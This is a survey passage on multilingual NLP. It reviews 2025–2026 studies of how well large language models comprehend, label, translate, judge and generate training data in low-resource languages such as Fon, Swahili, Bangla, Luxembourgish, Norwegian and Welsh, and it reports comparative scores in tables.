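*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) measures the first step on its own by changing only the language of a text. The texts were 150 articles from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators publish in more than 1,000 languages. Five models read each article in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, from Basque and Icelandic to Fon and Aymara. The questions and answers were always in English. A model that labels Aymara tweets is in much the same position, since it reads Aymara and usually replies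 with an English word or a number.

Da Silva and Eicher scored the answers by token F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On questions that called for inference or interpretation, the models averaged 0.456 when they read English and 0.077 (about 17%) less when they read the other 16 languages. Their score fell by 0.061 even in Portuguese, which has plenty of data, so most of the average loss comes from the text not being in English.

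The drop in score from English to the other languages was 0.062 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.063 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 0.078 for Kimi K3, 0.084 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude also had the highest score in English (0.489), so it still scored about 0.39 in the other languages, slightly above the average for all five models. A model with a small drop is therefore not necessarily the best at reading a low-resource language.

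The loss grows unevenly as data shrinks. In the six-class scheme, the average loss was between 0.063 and 0.070 for classes 2 to 4 and rose to 0.085 for class 1. The loss for Fon, the only language from class 0, was 0.104. However, the loss was smaller for Swahili than for Portuguese, which has more data.

These losses look modest partly because a model can often answer without the article. When Da Silva and Eicher gave four of the models 36 of the questions with no article, the models still scored 0.285, using general knowledge and hints in the questions. The table shows how much the article added to that score.

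| Language of the article | Gain from reading it | Share of the English gain |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.147 | 100% |
| Swahili | 0.090 | 61% |
| Portuguese | 0.087 | 59% |
| Samoan | 0.087 | 59% |
| Aymara | 0.026 | 18% |
| Ayacucho Quechua | 0.016 | 11% |
| Fon | 0.006 | 4% |

In Fon the models did almost as well without the article as with it. Their score was still about two-thirds of the English one, so someone who saw only those two scores might think the models understood Fon moderately well. A labeller with the same problem would still give every Fon text a label. With 36 questions, the small differences in the table mean little, but the drop from Samoan to Aymara is large.

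The loss also depended on the type of question. It was 0.242 for questions that asked the model to find a fact stated in the text, and 0.044 for questions about the purpose or main argument of the whole article. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because answers to broad questions can be worded in many ways and so score low even in English. But the broad questions still lost only about half as much after da Silva and Eicher put the levels on a common scale. When they gave the models only the paragraphs a question was about, in a test on 40 articles, the gap widened from 0.118 to 0.146, possibly because a long text repeats itself and a model that misses a word in one place can recover the meaning from another. If so, a tweet is harder to label than a news story in the same language.

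The articles probably make the models look better than they are, because they are translations from English and many had been online for years before the models were trained. The gap was 0.076 on articles that a model could have seen in training and 0.086 on newer ones. On FLORES-200, a standard set of translated sentences, three of the models had an average gap of 0.136, and a gap of 0.300 in Fon. Token F1 is also a crude measure. When English speakers compared pairs of answers from the same model, they preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 62% of the 138 comparisons where they had a preference.

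### Sentiment

Sentiment labels mark a text as positive, negative or neutral. The best-known test of models' sentiment labels across languages is *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo labelled about 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages for sentiment, emotions, offensiveness and moral themes. The prompts were a few sentences long and gave no examples. Eight of the languages were African, and in those the models labelled only the sentiment of tweets.

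Rathje and colleagues compared the labels with those of human annotators, then compared the results with those of the best published classifier for each dataset. For the African languages, that classifier was a model trained on labelled tweets. The scores below are F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The averages are calculated from their figures.

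| Language or group | Best GPT model | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.682 | 0.826 |
| Yoruba | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.661 | 0.726 |
| Amharic | 0.646 | 0.640 |
| Igbo | 0.622 | 0.830 |
| Swahili | 0.560 | 0.657 |
| Twi | 0.505 | 0.675 |
| Tsonga | 0.448 | 0.607 |
| Average of the eight African languages | 0.601 | 0.720 |
| Average of six tests in English, Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish | 0.751 | 0.754 |

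In the better-resourced languages, the GPT models matched the trained classifiers without being given any examples. In the African languages, they scored 12 points lower on average and did as well as the classifiers only in Amharic. The comparison also favors GPT, because Rathje and colleagues chose the best of the three models for each language after seeing the scores. Their title is fair for Arabic and Turkish, but the Tsonga score of 0.448 is not far above the roughly one third expected from random guessing among three labels.

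Scores on the African languages don't follow the amount of data available. Swahili has far more text online than Kinyarwanda, but GPT scored 10 points lower on Swahili, and the trained classifier scored 7 points lower. The most likely reason is that the Swahili tweets were harder, or that the people who labelled them were less consistent, which would lower F1 because it always depends on the human labels as well as the model.

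*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), a study mainly about the quality of human labels, also tested models newer than GPT-4 on labelling sentiment in Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa. GPT-5 scored 56.8 out of 100 without examples and 62.2 with a few, while Gemini 3 scored about 57 either way. Both now beat the best classifier trained on the dataset, a small model built for African languages, which scored 53.6. But GPT-5's 62 is close to the average of 60 that the GPT models reached in the eight African languages in 2024. The tweets and annotators differ, so models may still have improved, but these scores give little support to the idea that newer models have solved the problem.

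The evidence that a model can replace a person is better in languages with more data. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026) compares GPT-5's labels with human labels on 2,700 tweets about markets, written in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish. Three people labelled each tweet as positive or negative without seeing the model's labels. GPT-5's agreement with their majority label was 0.80, and their agreement with one another was between 0.67 and 0.71.

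Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because a majority is more reliable than one person. In the earlier example of three Yoruba speakers who were each right 80% of the time, two speakers agreed on 68% of the texts, which is within the range here. A fourth speaker of the same ability would match the majority about 74% of the time. If the figures are plain percentages, GPT-5's 80% is still higher. However, the task had no neutral label, and GPT-4 had gone wrong in English and Arabic by calling too many neutral tweets positive or negative.

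### Hate speech

Hate speech is harder to label than sentiment because people disagree more about what counts as hateful. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students sorted them by majority vote into five kinds of hateful comment and a sixth category for harmless ones, which made up half of the collection. Seventeen models then sorted the same comments into the same six categories.

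Most of the models did badly. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 of 42% in the politician category. No model met Hasan and colleagues' standard for a "human-like" annotator, which required an F1 and a kappa of at least 85%, along with stable answers and good reasons.

One test for bias measured how often a model's labels changed when the prompt gave it a different annotator identity, such as "female" or "not female". GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels between "journalist" and "not journalist", while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 changed fewer than 1% between "female" and "not female". Whether an annotator's identity should matter is debatable, since real women and men may judge some comments differently, but 31% is too many labels to depend on one phrase in the prompt.

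Hasan and colleagues conclude that small models are often more reliable than large ones. They have good evidence for the weaker claim that larger models aren't necessarily more reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up in their lowest group, and two versions of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash were in the group above. Meta's Llama models followed the usual pattern, though, with the 70-billion-parameter version ranked above three smaller ones. The sizes given for the OpenAI and Google models are also estimates. Stable labels aren't necessarily accurate either. Qwen's labels hardly ever changed, but its F1 was only a little above 41% in its weakest categories.

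Hasan and colleagues also tested four versions of the prompt, from a single line to detailed instructions with examples. Some models' scores varied greatly between versions, while those of OpenAI's o1 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were fairly steady. Each model also had to give short reasons for its label, and these closely resembled the reasons people had written, even when the label was wrong. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure gives high scores to almost everything, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. It is still a good reason not to check a model's labels by reading its explanations.

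Scores rose as Hasan and colleagues cut the number of labels step by step from six to two, and removing "offensive" helped most. Some of the gain comes from guessing, which succeeds more often when there are fewer labels. The rest probably comes from removing categories that overlap. One comment in the dataset reads, in translation, "Let Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB" (the Bangladesh Cricket Board). The annotators labeled this violence, but "offensive" would also be a reasonable answer.

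All 17 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. Overlapping categories are a problem for any model.

### Names and grammar

A label can also apply to a few words inside a text. The most common example is named entity recognition, the task of marking every person, place and organisation. For *Universal NER*, volunteers have marked names in 22 languages using one set of guidelines. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave the same guidelines to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and compared the models' labels with the human labels.

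Claude did best of the three models, with an average F1 of 0.497, against 0.741 for one human annotator compared with another. The languages were mostly well resourced, including Swedish, Japanese and Korean, so a lack of data can't be the main explanation for the gap. In one English dataset, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 mini marked 1,262, many of them presumably general references such as "the company". Even if it had found all 682, its F1 would have been only about 0.70 (2 × 682 / (682 + 1,262)). In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did. Applying the same correction to every language would therefore make the labels worse in some of them.

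People's names were the easiest for models to label, as they were for human annotators. Places and organisations were harder because the same name can refer to either. For example, the White House is an organisation when it announces a policy and a place when a meeting happens there. The models also did not follow some of the finer rules in the guidelines, such as when to treat a country as an organisation. Blevins and colleagues deliberately didn't tune their prompts, and two of the three models were cheap ones, so better prompts or models might improve these results. Still, a much smaller and older model that they trained on labelled data from one European language usually scored above 0.60 when they tested it on another.

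Models have a similar problem with grammatical labels in languages with less data. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests models on nine African languages. With one example in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 82.6% of words the right part of speech. It linked 69.7% of words to the right word elsewhere in the sentence, such as a subject to its verb, and got both the link and the type of relation right for 51.9%. Part-of-speech accuracy ranged from 90.3% in Wolof to 70.0% in Xhosa, whose words carry much more grammatical information.

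Labelling every word is closer to writing than to judging, because the errors build up. If a model labels 82.6% of words correctly and its mistakes are independent, it would label a whole ten-word sentence correctly only 15% of the time.

### Opinions about language in Luxembourg

Luxembourgish has about 400,000 speakers, nearly all of whom also know French or German. Readers of the national broadcaster's website often argue about the language, and in *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026) wanted models to sort those arguments. They split 300 comments, half of them about language, into 1,524 sentences. Two of the researchers, both specialists, labelled the sentences from the comments about language. They used five categories (national identity, the health of the language, who belongs in the country, who is responsible for the situation, and the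 status of each language) and a sixth label for sentences that fit none of these. Their kappa before they discussed their differences was 0.66, which would not have met the 85% standard in the Bangla study.

GPT-5 performed best overall, and it was much better at detecting that a sentence expressed an opinion about language than at classifying the opinion. Its F1 was 0.93 for "none" and between 0.32 and 0.54 for the five opinion categories. Milano and colleagues' figures imply that it detected about 76% of the sentences that expressed one of the five opinions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. This makes it useful to a linguist who wants to pull the relevant comments out of a million, but not for counting how many readers blame somebody for the state of Luxembourgish, because it found only a fifth of the sentences in that category.

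One sentence says that people should use more Luxembourgish words instead of German or French ones. The specialists labelled it as being about the status of languages. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model chose the health of the language, and Mistral's Magistral chose identity because of the word "we". None of these labels came from misreading the sentence, and a newcomer to the project might have chosen either one. The specialists had written in the instructions that "we" and "our" often signal identity, and some of the models applied this far too widely.

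Instructions affected the scores more than anything else. Milano and colleagues first gave older OpenAI models only the category names, then added definitions and examples. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.49 to 0.78, while the score of o3, a reasoning model, rose less, from 0.73 to 0.81.

### Which labels survive

A model's labels can be good for one question and poor for another, even on the same posts. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label English social media posts about stress, and then Google Translate's Swahili versions of the same posts. The model labeled whether each post was about COVID and whether it described a source of stress.

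| Label | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Swahili | Errors per 100 posts, English | Errors per 100 posts, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About COVID | 96.4% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Describes a source of stress | 90.3% | 82.3% | 9.7 | 17.7 |

The errors roughly doubled for both labels, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the more subjective label lost twice as many percentage points. The topic label is still the better one in Swahili, mainly because it was easier to begin with. A model's results in English may therefore be a fair guide to which labels will be better or worse in another language, but they are little help in predicting how large the errors will be. The test covers one language and two labels, and no Swahili speaker checked the translations. Bad translations would normally exaggerate the drop by making the Swahili posts harder to label, though Zhang and colleagues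 argue that the true drop is probably larger.

Across all these studies, models do best on topics and yes-or-no questions. These need only the gist, and a text usually gives several clues to it. This is consistent with the comprehension tests, where scores fell least on yes-or-no questions, and much less on questions about an article's overall purpose than on questions about a single stated fact. Models also label positive or negative sentiment well in languages with enough data. They fail on labels that depend on a single word or a fine definition, such as the type of hate speech, the grammatical relation between two words, or whether "the White House" refers to a place in a given sentence.

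A model can mislabel text because of a problem with the category's definition or with the language. GPT-5 mini marked nearly twice as many names as people did in English, which it reads well, so its problem there was the definition. The models that gained almost nothing from reading Fon articles had a problem with the language. Trying the categories on English text first helps distinguish the two problems. A category that fails in English will almost certainly fail in Fon too, and better instructions are the more likely fix. If it works in English but fails in Fon, better instructions probably won't help.

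### Translating first

Models read English best and translate into it better than out of it, so translating a text into English before labelling it might help. Milano and colleagues tested this by translating every comment into German, French and English with Google Translate. The table gives weighted F1, which counts each category in proportion to its size.

| Model | Luxembourgish | German | French | English |
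|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.558 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.514 |
| Magistral Small | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.461 | 0.462 |

GPT-5 scored 0.038 higher in English than on the original text, which was the best result overall. DeepSeek scored 0.047 lower in English and did best on the original. German, the closest relative of Luxembourgish among the three, was no better than French for any model except DeepSeek. Milano and colleagues also corrected about 700 of the translated sentences by hand. On those, GPT-5's advantage in English was 0.003, compared with 0.032 on the sentences where they had fixed only the names of countries and languages. The two groups contain different sentences, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives no reason to think that better translations would help. They advise keeping the original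 text, which seems right given such small gains, at least for Luxembourgish.

Translation helps when the labeller gains more from English than the text loses on the way. Suppose a model labels English posts correctly 90% of the time and the original posts 80% of the time, with two labels to choose from. Suppose also that the model can only guess when the translation has lost the evidence for the label. If the evidence survives in a share *s* of the posts, its accuracy on translations is

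0.9 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*)

which is above 80% only if *s* is more than three-quarters. For a topic label that is an easy condition to meet, because the names and main nouns usually come through. For tone it is harder.

Comments about language can lose meaning in translation. In Luxembourg, the French phrase "En français, s'il vous plaît" ("In French, please"), which shop and restaurant staff use when customers speak Luxembourgish, has become shorthand for an unwillingness to integrate. When a comment quoting the phrase is translated into French, the phrase no longer stands out as French. Milano and colleagues also kept readers' odd spellings in the original, since a choice of spelling can express a view about the language. Translators normally remove such spellings. In the Bangla comment about Papon, an English reader may see only the threat, because hitting a person with a shoe is a conventional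 insult in South Asia.

People also translate in the other direction, to reuse a dataset with its labels in a new language. Md. Najib Hasan, who led the Bangla hate speech study, also led *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR* (Hasan, Rain and colleagues, 2026), which studied this. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Llama 3.3 each labelled 6,908 Bangla texts, a majority vote decided the labels, and people checked the result. About half the texts were literary, including idioms, poems and dialogue, and the rest were about history and culture. Three other models then translated the texts among Bangla, English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian.

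On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-4o mini's translations from Bangla into English scored 93 out of 100 for the cultural texts and 79 for the literary ones. Its translations into Arabic scored 76 and 36. The lower scores for idioms and poems are consistent with translation losing figurative meaning first. Hasan, Rain and colleagues go further and conclude that translation is too unreliable for reusing labels whenever a task depends on implied meaning.

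Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. One of their measures of implied meaning, the share of words two texts have in common, was almost zero for every translation into Chinese, even from English. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the measure probably failed. With the two better translators, another measure stayed between about 66 and 73 for nearly every pair of languages, a range too narrow to show much difference between them. They also report that translations into Bangla keep more meaning than translations out of it, but GPT-4o mini's METEOR score, which is based on matching words, was much higher from Bangla into English (52) than from English into Bangla (23).

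Having speakers of Arabic or Russian relabel the translated texts would show directly how many labels had changed. Neither this study nor the Swahili one did this. Claude's accuracy on the stress label fell by eight points in Swahili, which may be because the translation lost the signs of stress or because Claude missed them.

Luxembourgish is closely related to German and has a usable translation service. In the smallest languages, translating text before labeling it runs into the same obstacle as making training data from Mossi, because models that gain almost nothing from being given an article in Fon can't be expected to translate it well.

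## Training models on machine judgements and labels

A researcher can evaluate a model's labels by training a second model on them and testing what it has learned, instead of having native speakers check each label. This test is indirect, since the second model may do well because of what it already knew or because its task didn't need accurate labels.

### A Norwegian model with a judge that writes poor Norwegian

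Post-training normally uses thousands of example conversations, and few exist outside English and Chinese. Most projects in other languages machine-translate English conversations, so the model learns translationese. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in Norwegian Bokmål, a language with about 5 million speakers.

They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of the multilingual model Mistral Nemo that had gone through further pretraining on Norwegian text. They then trained it briefly on 1,000 English questions and answers, so that it learned to respond to requests without forgetting its Norwegian. In the last stage, the model practised on Norwegian prompts. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge graded each answer from 1 to 10. The judge was the ordinary chat version of Mistral Nemo. Training then made the better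 answers more likely, using

advantage = (grade − average grade of the eight answers) / standard deviation of the eight grades

If a judge gives an answer a 7 when the eight answers to the same prompt average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, that answer's advantage is 1, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like it. A judge that is always two points too generous does no harm, because subtracting the average removes the extra points. The judge only has to rank the eight answers, which is easier than giving grades that mean the same thing across prompts. But if it gives all eight the same grade, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

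The model learned only from its own sentences, not the judge's. For comparison, Samuel and colleagues trained a second model from the same starting point on machine translations of human-written English answers. Five native speakers then read 300 pairs of answers and chose the more fluent answer in each, ignoring whether the content was right.

The model trained with the judge won 67.5% of its comparisons with the model trained on translations, counting ties as half a win. About a third of the 100 comparisons were ties, so it won roughly 51 and lost 16. Compared with the judge's own writing, the model trained with the judge won 91.8% of the time and the model trained on translations won 87.5%. Both models had the extra Norwegian pretraining and the judge did not, so most of their lead over the judge probably comes from pretraining.

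### Eight judges

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the last stage with eight different judges. To rely less on native speakers, they built an automatic fluency scorer from learners' essays in Norwegian, with corrections, and from sentences machine-translated into English and back. Where the speakers had clearly preferred one answer, the scorer agreed with them 85.5% of the time, about as often as a single speaker agreed with the group. In the table, understanding is accuracy on a Norwegian reading test.

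| Judge | Judge's understanding | Judge's fluency | Trained model's fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |

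The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39 to 84, while the trained models all scored between 92 and 94. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.07. The scorer may rate the trained models somewhat too highly, since it is a further-trained version of NorMistral 11B. That could raise all eight scores in the last column, but it wouldn't explain why they are so similar.

### What the judges contributed

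The judges hardly had to recognise good Norwegian. Their instructions listed correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, and the closest criterion to fluency was whether the text was easy to read. The result would probably have been similar if none of the judges could tell natural Norwegian from clumsy Norwegian, so this table doesn't prove that a model can recognise good Norwegian without being able to write it.

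Samuel and colleagues found that this kind of training preserves fluency but can't teach it. The fluency score rose from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 training steps only because the model stopped answering some prompts in English. The judge's instructions capped the grade for an English answer at 2, and any of the eight judges could spot English. The training also penalised drifting from the starting model, which probably helped preserve fluency. A judge that gave random grades would have been a useful control, and might well have left the Norwegian just as fluent but the answers less helpful.

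The judge had to recognise helpful answers. It was given an English reference answer written by a person and ten worked examples of grading, and it wrote its reasoning in English. It mainly had to understand a Norwegian answer well enough to compare it with an English one, which is close to translating out of Norwegian. All eight judges could do this, since their understanding scores were between 86 and 92. The experiment didn't test a judge that understands only half of what it reads. In Amharic, model judges sorting replies to harmful requests did no better than giving every reply the same label, and a judge that weak could reward the wrong answers in fluent Amharic.

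The method also needs a model that already writes the language well, so there must be enough text to pretrain one. Norwegian has far more text than most languages called low-resource, and several groups had already pretrained models on it. Where such a model exists, avoiding translations is worthwhile. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 English examples into Norwegian before the brief first round of training, the final fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0. The harm depends on the translation system. Models trained entirely on translated answers scored 85.7 with the best system and 68.2 with the smallest. A language like Wolof has worse translation systems than Norwegian, so it would gain more from avoiding translation, but it is much less likely to have a fluent base model.

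Whitehouse and colleagues came closer to using training results to test how well a judge assesses language. They trained a model on grades for how native its answers sounded. Speakers preferred the new answers, though by a smaller margin than a model judge did.

### Writing examples or labelling texts

Suppose someone wants to sort Welsh requests to a voice assistant by what the user wants, such as the weather or a recipe. They can ask a large model to label each request, or they can ask it to write Welsh requests for each category and train a small classifier on those. If models understand a language better than they write it, labelling should work better.

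In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3 70B was usually more useful for writing training examples than for labelling text itself. They had it write up to 200 examples per label in 11 languages, for sorting texts by topic, sentiment and the user's intent, then check its own examples and reject the bad ones. Small models trained on as few as 50 of the remaining examples usually outperformed Llama-3 70B at labelling.

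Pecher and colleagues class Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh as low-resource. In these five languages, the gain averaged 13 percentage points for XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model that takes little compute to train, and 18 points for small chat models that were trained further. The corresponding gains in English and German were 5 to 6 points and 11 points. Unlike other groupings, theirs puts Swahili in the middle group, above Romanian.

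The gains differed widely between tasks. On sentiment, XLM-RoBERTa never beat Llama-3 70B, and only approached it in the low-resource languages when it had all 400 examples. On topics, the gain was at most 5 points. For the overall gain to average 13 points, the gain on intent must have averaged about 34 or more. So the overall gain comes mostly from intent, a task with ten categories.

The comparison also favours writing over labelling. Llama-3 70B's prompt included ten human-written examples per label, or about 100 for the ten intents, when it wrote examples, but none when it labelled texts. Human examples show where one category ends and another begins, which is what models most often get wrong, as in the Luxembourgish study. A fair test would include the same examples in the labelling prompt. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from Llama-3 70B's writing and how much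 from the human examples.

The small classifiers also didn't need well-written training examples. A clumsy Welsh request that contains *tywydd* ("weather") still teaches a classifier to connect that word with weather. XLM-RoBERTa had already learned some Welsh in pretraining, as the Norwegian model had learned Norwegian, and the synthetic examples mainly taught it the task. The results are therefore compatible with a model that reads Welsh better than it writes it.

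### Synthetic data against human data

Human examples were still better when there were enough of them. Pecher and colleagues found little difference between training XLM-RoBERTa on synthetic and on human data with up to 100 examples. With 400, the model trained on human data scored up to 10 points higher in the low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 points higher in English and German. The human examples kept adding new information, while the synthetic ones became repetitive. A speaker could label 400 short texts in under four hours at half a minute each, so synthetic data makes most sense where there are no speakers to ask or no real texts to label.

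*A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared ways of writing such data in the same 11 languages. Four models from the Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families wrote 100 examples per label, with different kinds of help in the prompt. One of the most reliable methods gave the model ten human examples in the target language and then had it reject its own bad samples.

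The table gives results for that method. The first column of figures shows how many F1 points lower a classifier scored when trained on the synthetic data than when trained on the same amount of human data. The second shows how many points the classifier gained when the model filtered out its own bad samples. Both are calculated from Anikina and colleagues' scores, averaged over topic, sentiment and intent.

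| Language | Shortfall against human data | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| German | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| English | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Azerbaijani | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Romanian | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Telugu | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Welsh | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| Swahili | 12.9 | 0.5 |

Anikina and colleagues single out Welsh for its large shortfall, but their scores imply a slightly larger one for Swahili. The Welsh figure also understates the weakness of the synthetic data. On Welsh sentiment, the classifier trained on synthetic data came within 4.4 points of the one trained on human data, mainly because the latter scored only 58.8, not far above guessing between two labels.

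The last column is evidence about judging, because filtering helps only if a model can tell its good samples from its bad ones. Filtering added 6.3 points in Welsh, far more than in English. In topic classification, the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B, rejected 65% of its own Welsh samples. Anikina and colleagues found that the rejected samples were often off topic, ungrammatical or in the wrong language. A sample in the wrong language is easy to spot, so the gain doesn't require fine judgement of Welsh. In Swahili, where the synthetic data was worst, filtering hardly helped, and on sentiment it made the classifier slightly worse.

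### Training a small model on a larger one's writing

A general assistant, unlike a classifier, has to write. In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) trained Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model with about 3 billion parameters, to make assistants in 54 low-resource languages for less than $50 per language. The training text came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which generated questions and answered them in each language, and translated 15,000 English conversations into it.

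Averaged over the 54 languages, the small model's accuracy rose by 8.8 points at sorting sentences by topic and by 9.9 points on a reading test. Its chrF++ score rose by 8.5 points for translation into English and by 13.1 points for translation from English. The table gives results for seven of the languages before and after training.

| Language | Topic accuracy, before | Topic accuracy, after | Translation from English, before | Translation from English, after |
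|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 26.4% | 51.2% | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| Maori | 49.3% | 68.2% | 11.3 | 36.7 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 59.7% | 64.7% | 10.4 | 32.3 |
| Yoruba | 62.2% | 67.2% | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Swahili | 73.6% | 74.6% | 20.1 | 38.8 |
| Bengali | 85.6% | 85.6% | 37.4 | 36.5 |
| Telugu | 86.6% | 86.1% | 40.2 | 40.3 |

The small model improved most in languages it had handled badly. It did not improve on these tests in Bengali and Telugu, which it already handled fairly well. Native speakers of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba from the research team also compared the trained and untrained versions' answers to 80 prompts, without knowing which was which, and mostly preferred the trained version's.

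These gains seem to conflict with the Romansh experiment, in which a translation system became worse at writing Romansh after training on Gemini's. Training on another model's text probably pulls the student towards the teacher's level. The Romansh system had learned from human translations and already wrote Sutsilvan better than Gemini, so training on Gemini's text made it worse. Granite could hardly write Maori, so GPT-OSS's Maori was an improvement, even if Maori speakers would find fault with it. The Norwegian model wrote better than its judges, so it made sense to train it only on their grades.

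The amount of training data also mattered. When Devine and colleagues limited it to an average of 6.5 million tokens per language, Granite's average score for translating from English into 14 languages fell from 20.0 before training to between 18 and 19. With the full data, 23 to 77 million tokens per language, the score rose to 30.7. A small project with only a little synthetic text could therefore end up with a model that writes worse than before. The method also fails in any language the teacher model can't write. Devine and colleagues give the example of Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, and mostly chose languages with at least 50,000 web documents.

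### Choosing text for pretraining

Models can also label text that people wrote instead of writing training text themselves, and developers use them this way to select pretraining data. A model grades a sample of web pages, usually for how educational they are. The developers then train a much smaller model to imitate the grades, because it needs little enough compute to grade billions of pages. They pretrain new models on the pages with the highest grades and check whether this improves benchmark results.

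Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, applied this to 35 European languages. They gave the instructions in English and had the models answer in English, explaining that models understand low-resource languages better than they write them. To choose their judges, they had people grade 511 English documents from 0 to 5, then machine-translated the documents into all 35 languages. Every model except the two smallest Llamas ranked the documents about equally well in every language. Because the documents were translations, the test can't show how well the models grade pages originally written in Irish or Maltese.

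Gemma-3 27B was among the best at ranking the documents but among the worst at matching people's exact grades, because it tended to grade a point too high. Ali and colleagues therefore avoided fixed pass marks. They kept a page only if all three small graders, trained on grades from Gemma, Mistral and Llama, placed it in the top 40% (or, in a stricter version, the top 30%). Selecting pages by rank solves the problem that Zhou and colleagues found with using one cut-off for every language.

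They then pretrained models with 2 billion parameters on the selected text in 13 of the languages, one language at a time. Compared with filtering by hand-written rules, the looser selection improved benchmark results by about 4% and kept about 5% more text. The stricter selection improved results by about 7% with 16% less text. Results improved clearly in almost all the languages, including Spanish and Polish, but not in Lithuanian or Ukrainian. In Lithuanian, the hand-written rules had already kept unusually educational pages, which left less room for improvement. The small graders also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which they had not seen in training.

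The graders were noticeably weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque, the most isolated languages in the set. Ali and colleagues suspect that the model the graders were built on was trained on too little text in these languages. None of the three was among the 13 languages the team used for pretraining, so we don't know whether the labels help in those languages.

#### Judging in the language or in English

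Two other projects did most of the judging in English. The gain in the table's first row, from the study by Ali and colleagues, is a relative change in the probability that the new models gave to right answers. The other gains are percentage points of average benchmark accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with it.

| Where the labels came from | Languages tested | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
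| Three models graded texts in each language | 13 | Hand-written rules | 4–7% |
| GPT-4o compared pairs of texts in each language | 18 | Random choice of 50% more text | 0.5 |
| Raters judged English texts, which GPT-4o then translated | 18 | Random choice of 50% more text | 2.3 |
| English classifiers scored translations into English | 21 | Hand-written rules | 2.4–2.9 |

The second and third rows come from *MuRating* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers English and 17 other languages, most of them well resourced. In the third row, four automatic raters voted on which of two English texts was better. GPT-4o then translated the pairs, and a multilingual model learned to reproduce the votes in the other languages. The gain in the third row is 1.8 points higher than in the second, which could be because GPT-4o judges less well outside English or because the third row used more raters.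 The extra raters could explain the whole difference, since combining four raters beat using the single one by 2.9 points when Chen and colleagues compared similar methods on English alone.

A smaller test by Chen and colleagues isolates the effect of language better. They translated English texts into Arabic and Spanish and had GPT-4o assess both versions 20 times. It often gave the English text and its translation different grades when it scored texts one at a time from 1 to 10, especially if they were of middling quality, but its preferences between two texts hardly changed with the language. The test covered only two languages besides English, both well-resourced, but the result is consistent with Whitehouse and colleagues' finding that model judges do better when they see two answers together.

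Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, went in the other direction and covered more languages. Qwen3-32B translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, and two existing English classifiers scored the translations. A small model then learned to predict those scores from the original pages. Models translate better into English than out of it, and the trained small model can score new pages without translating them.

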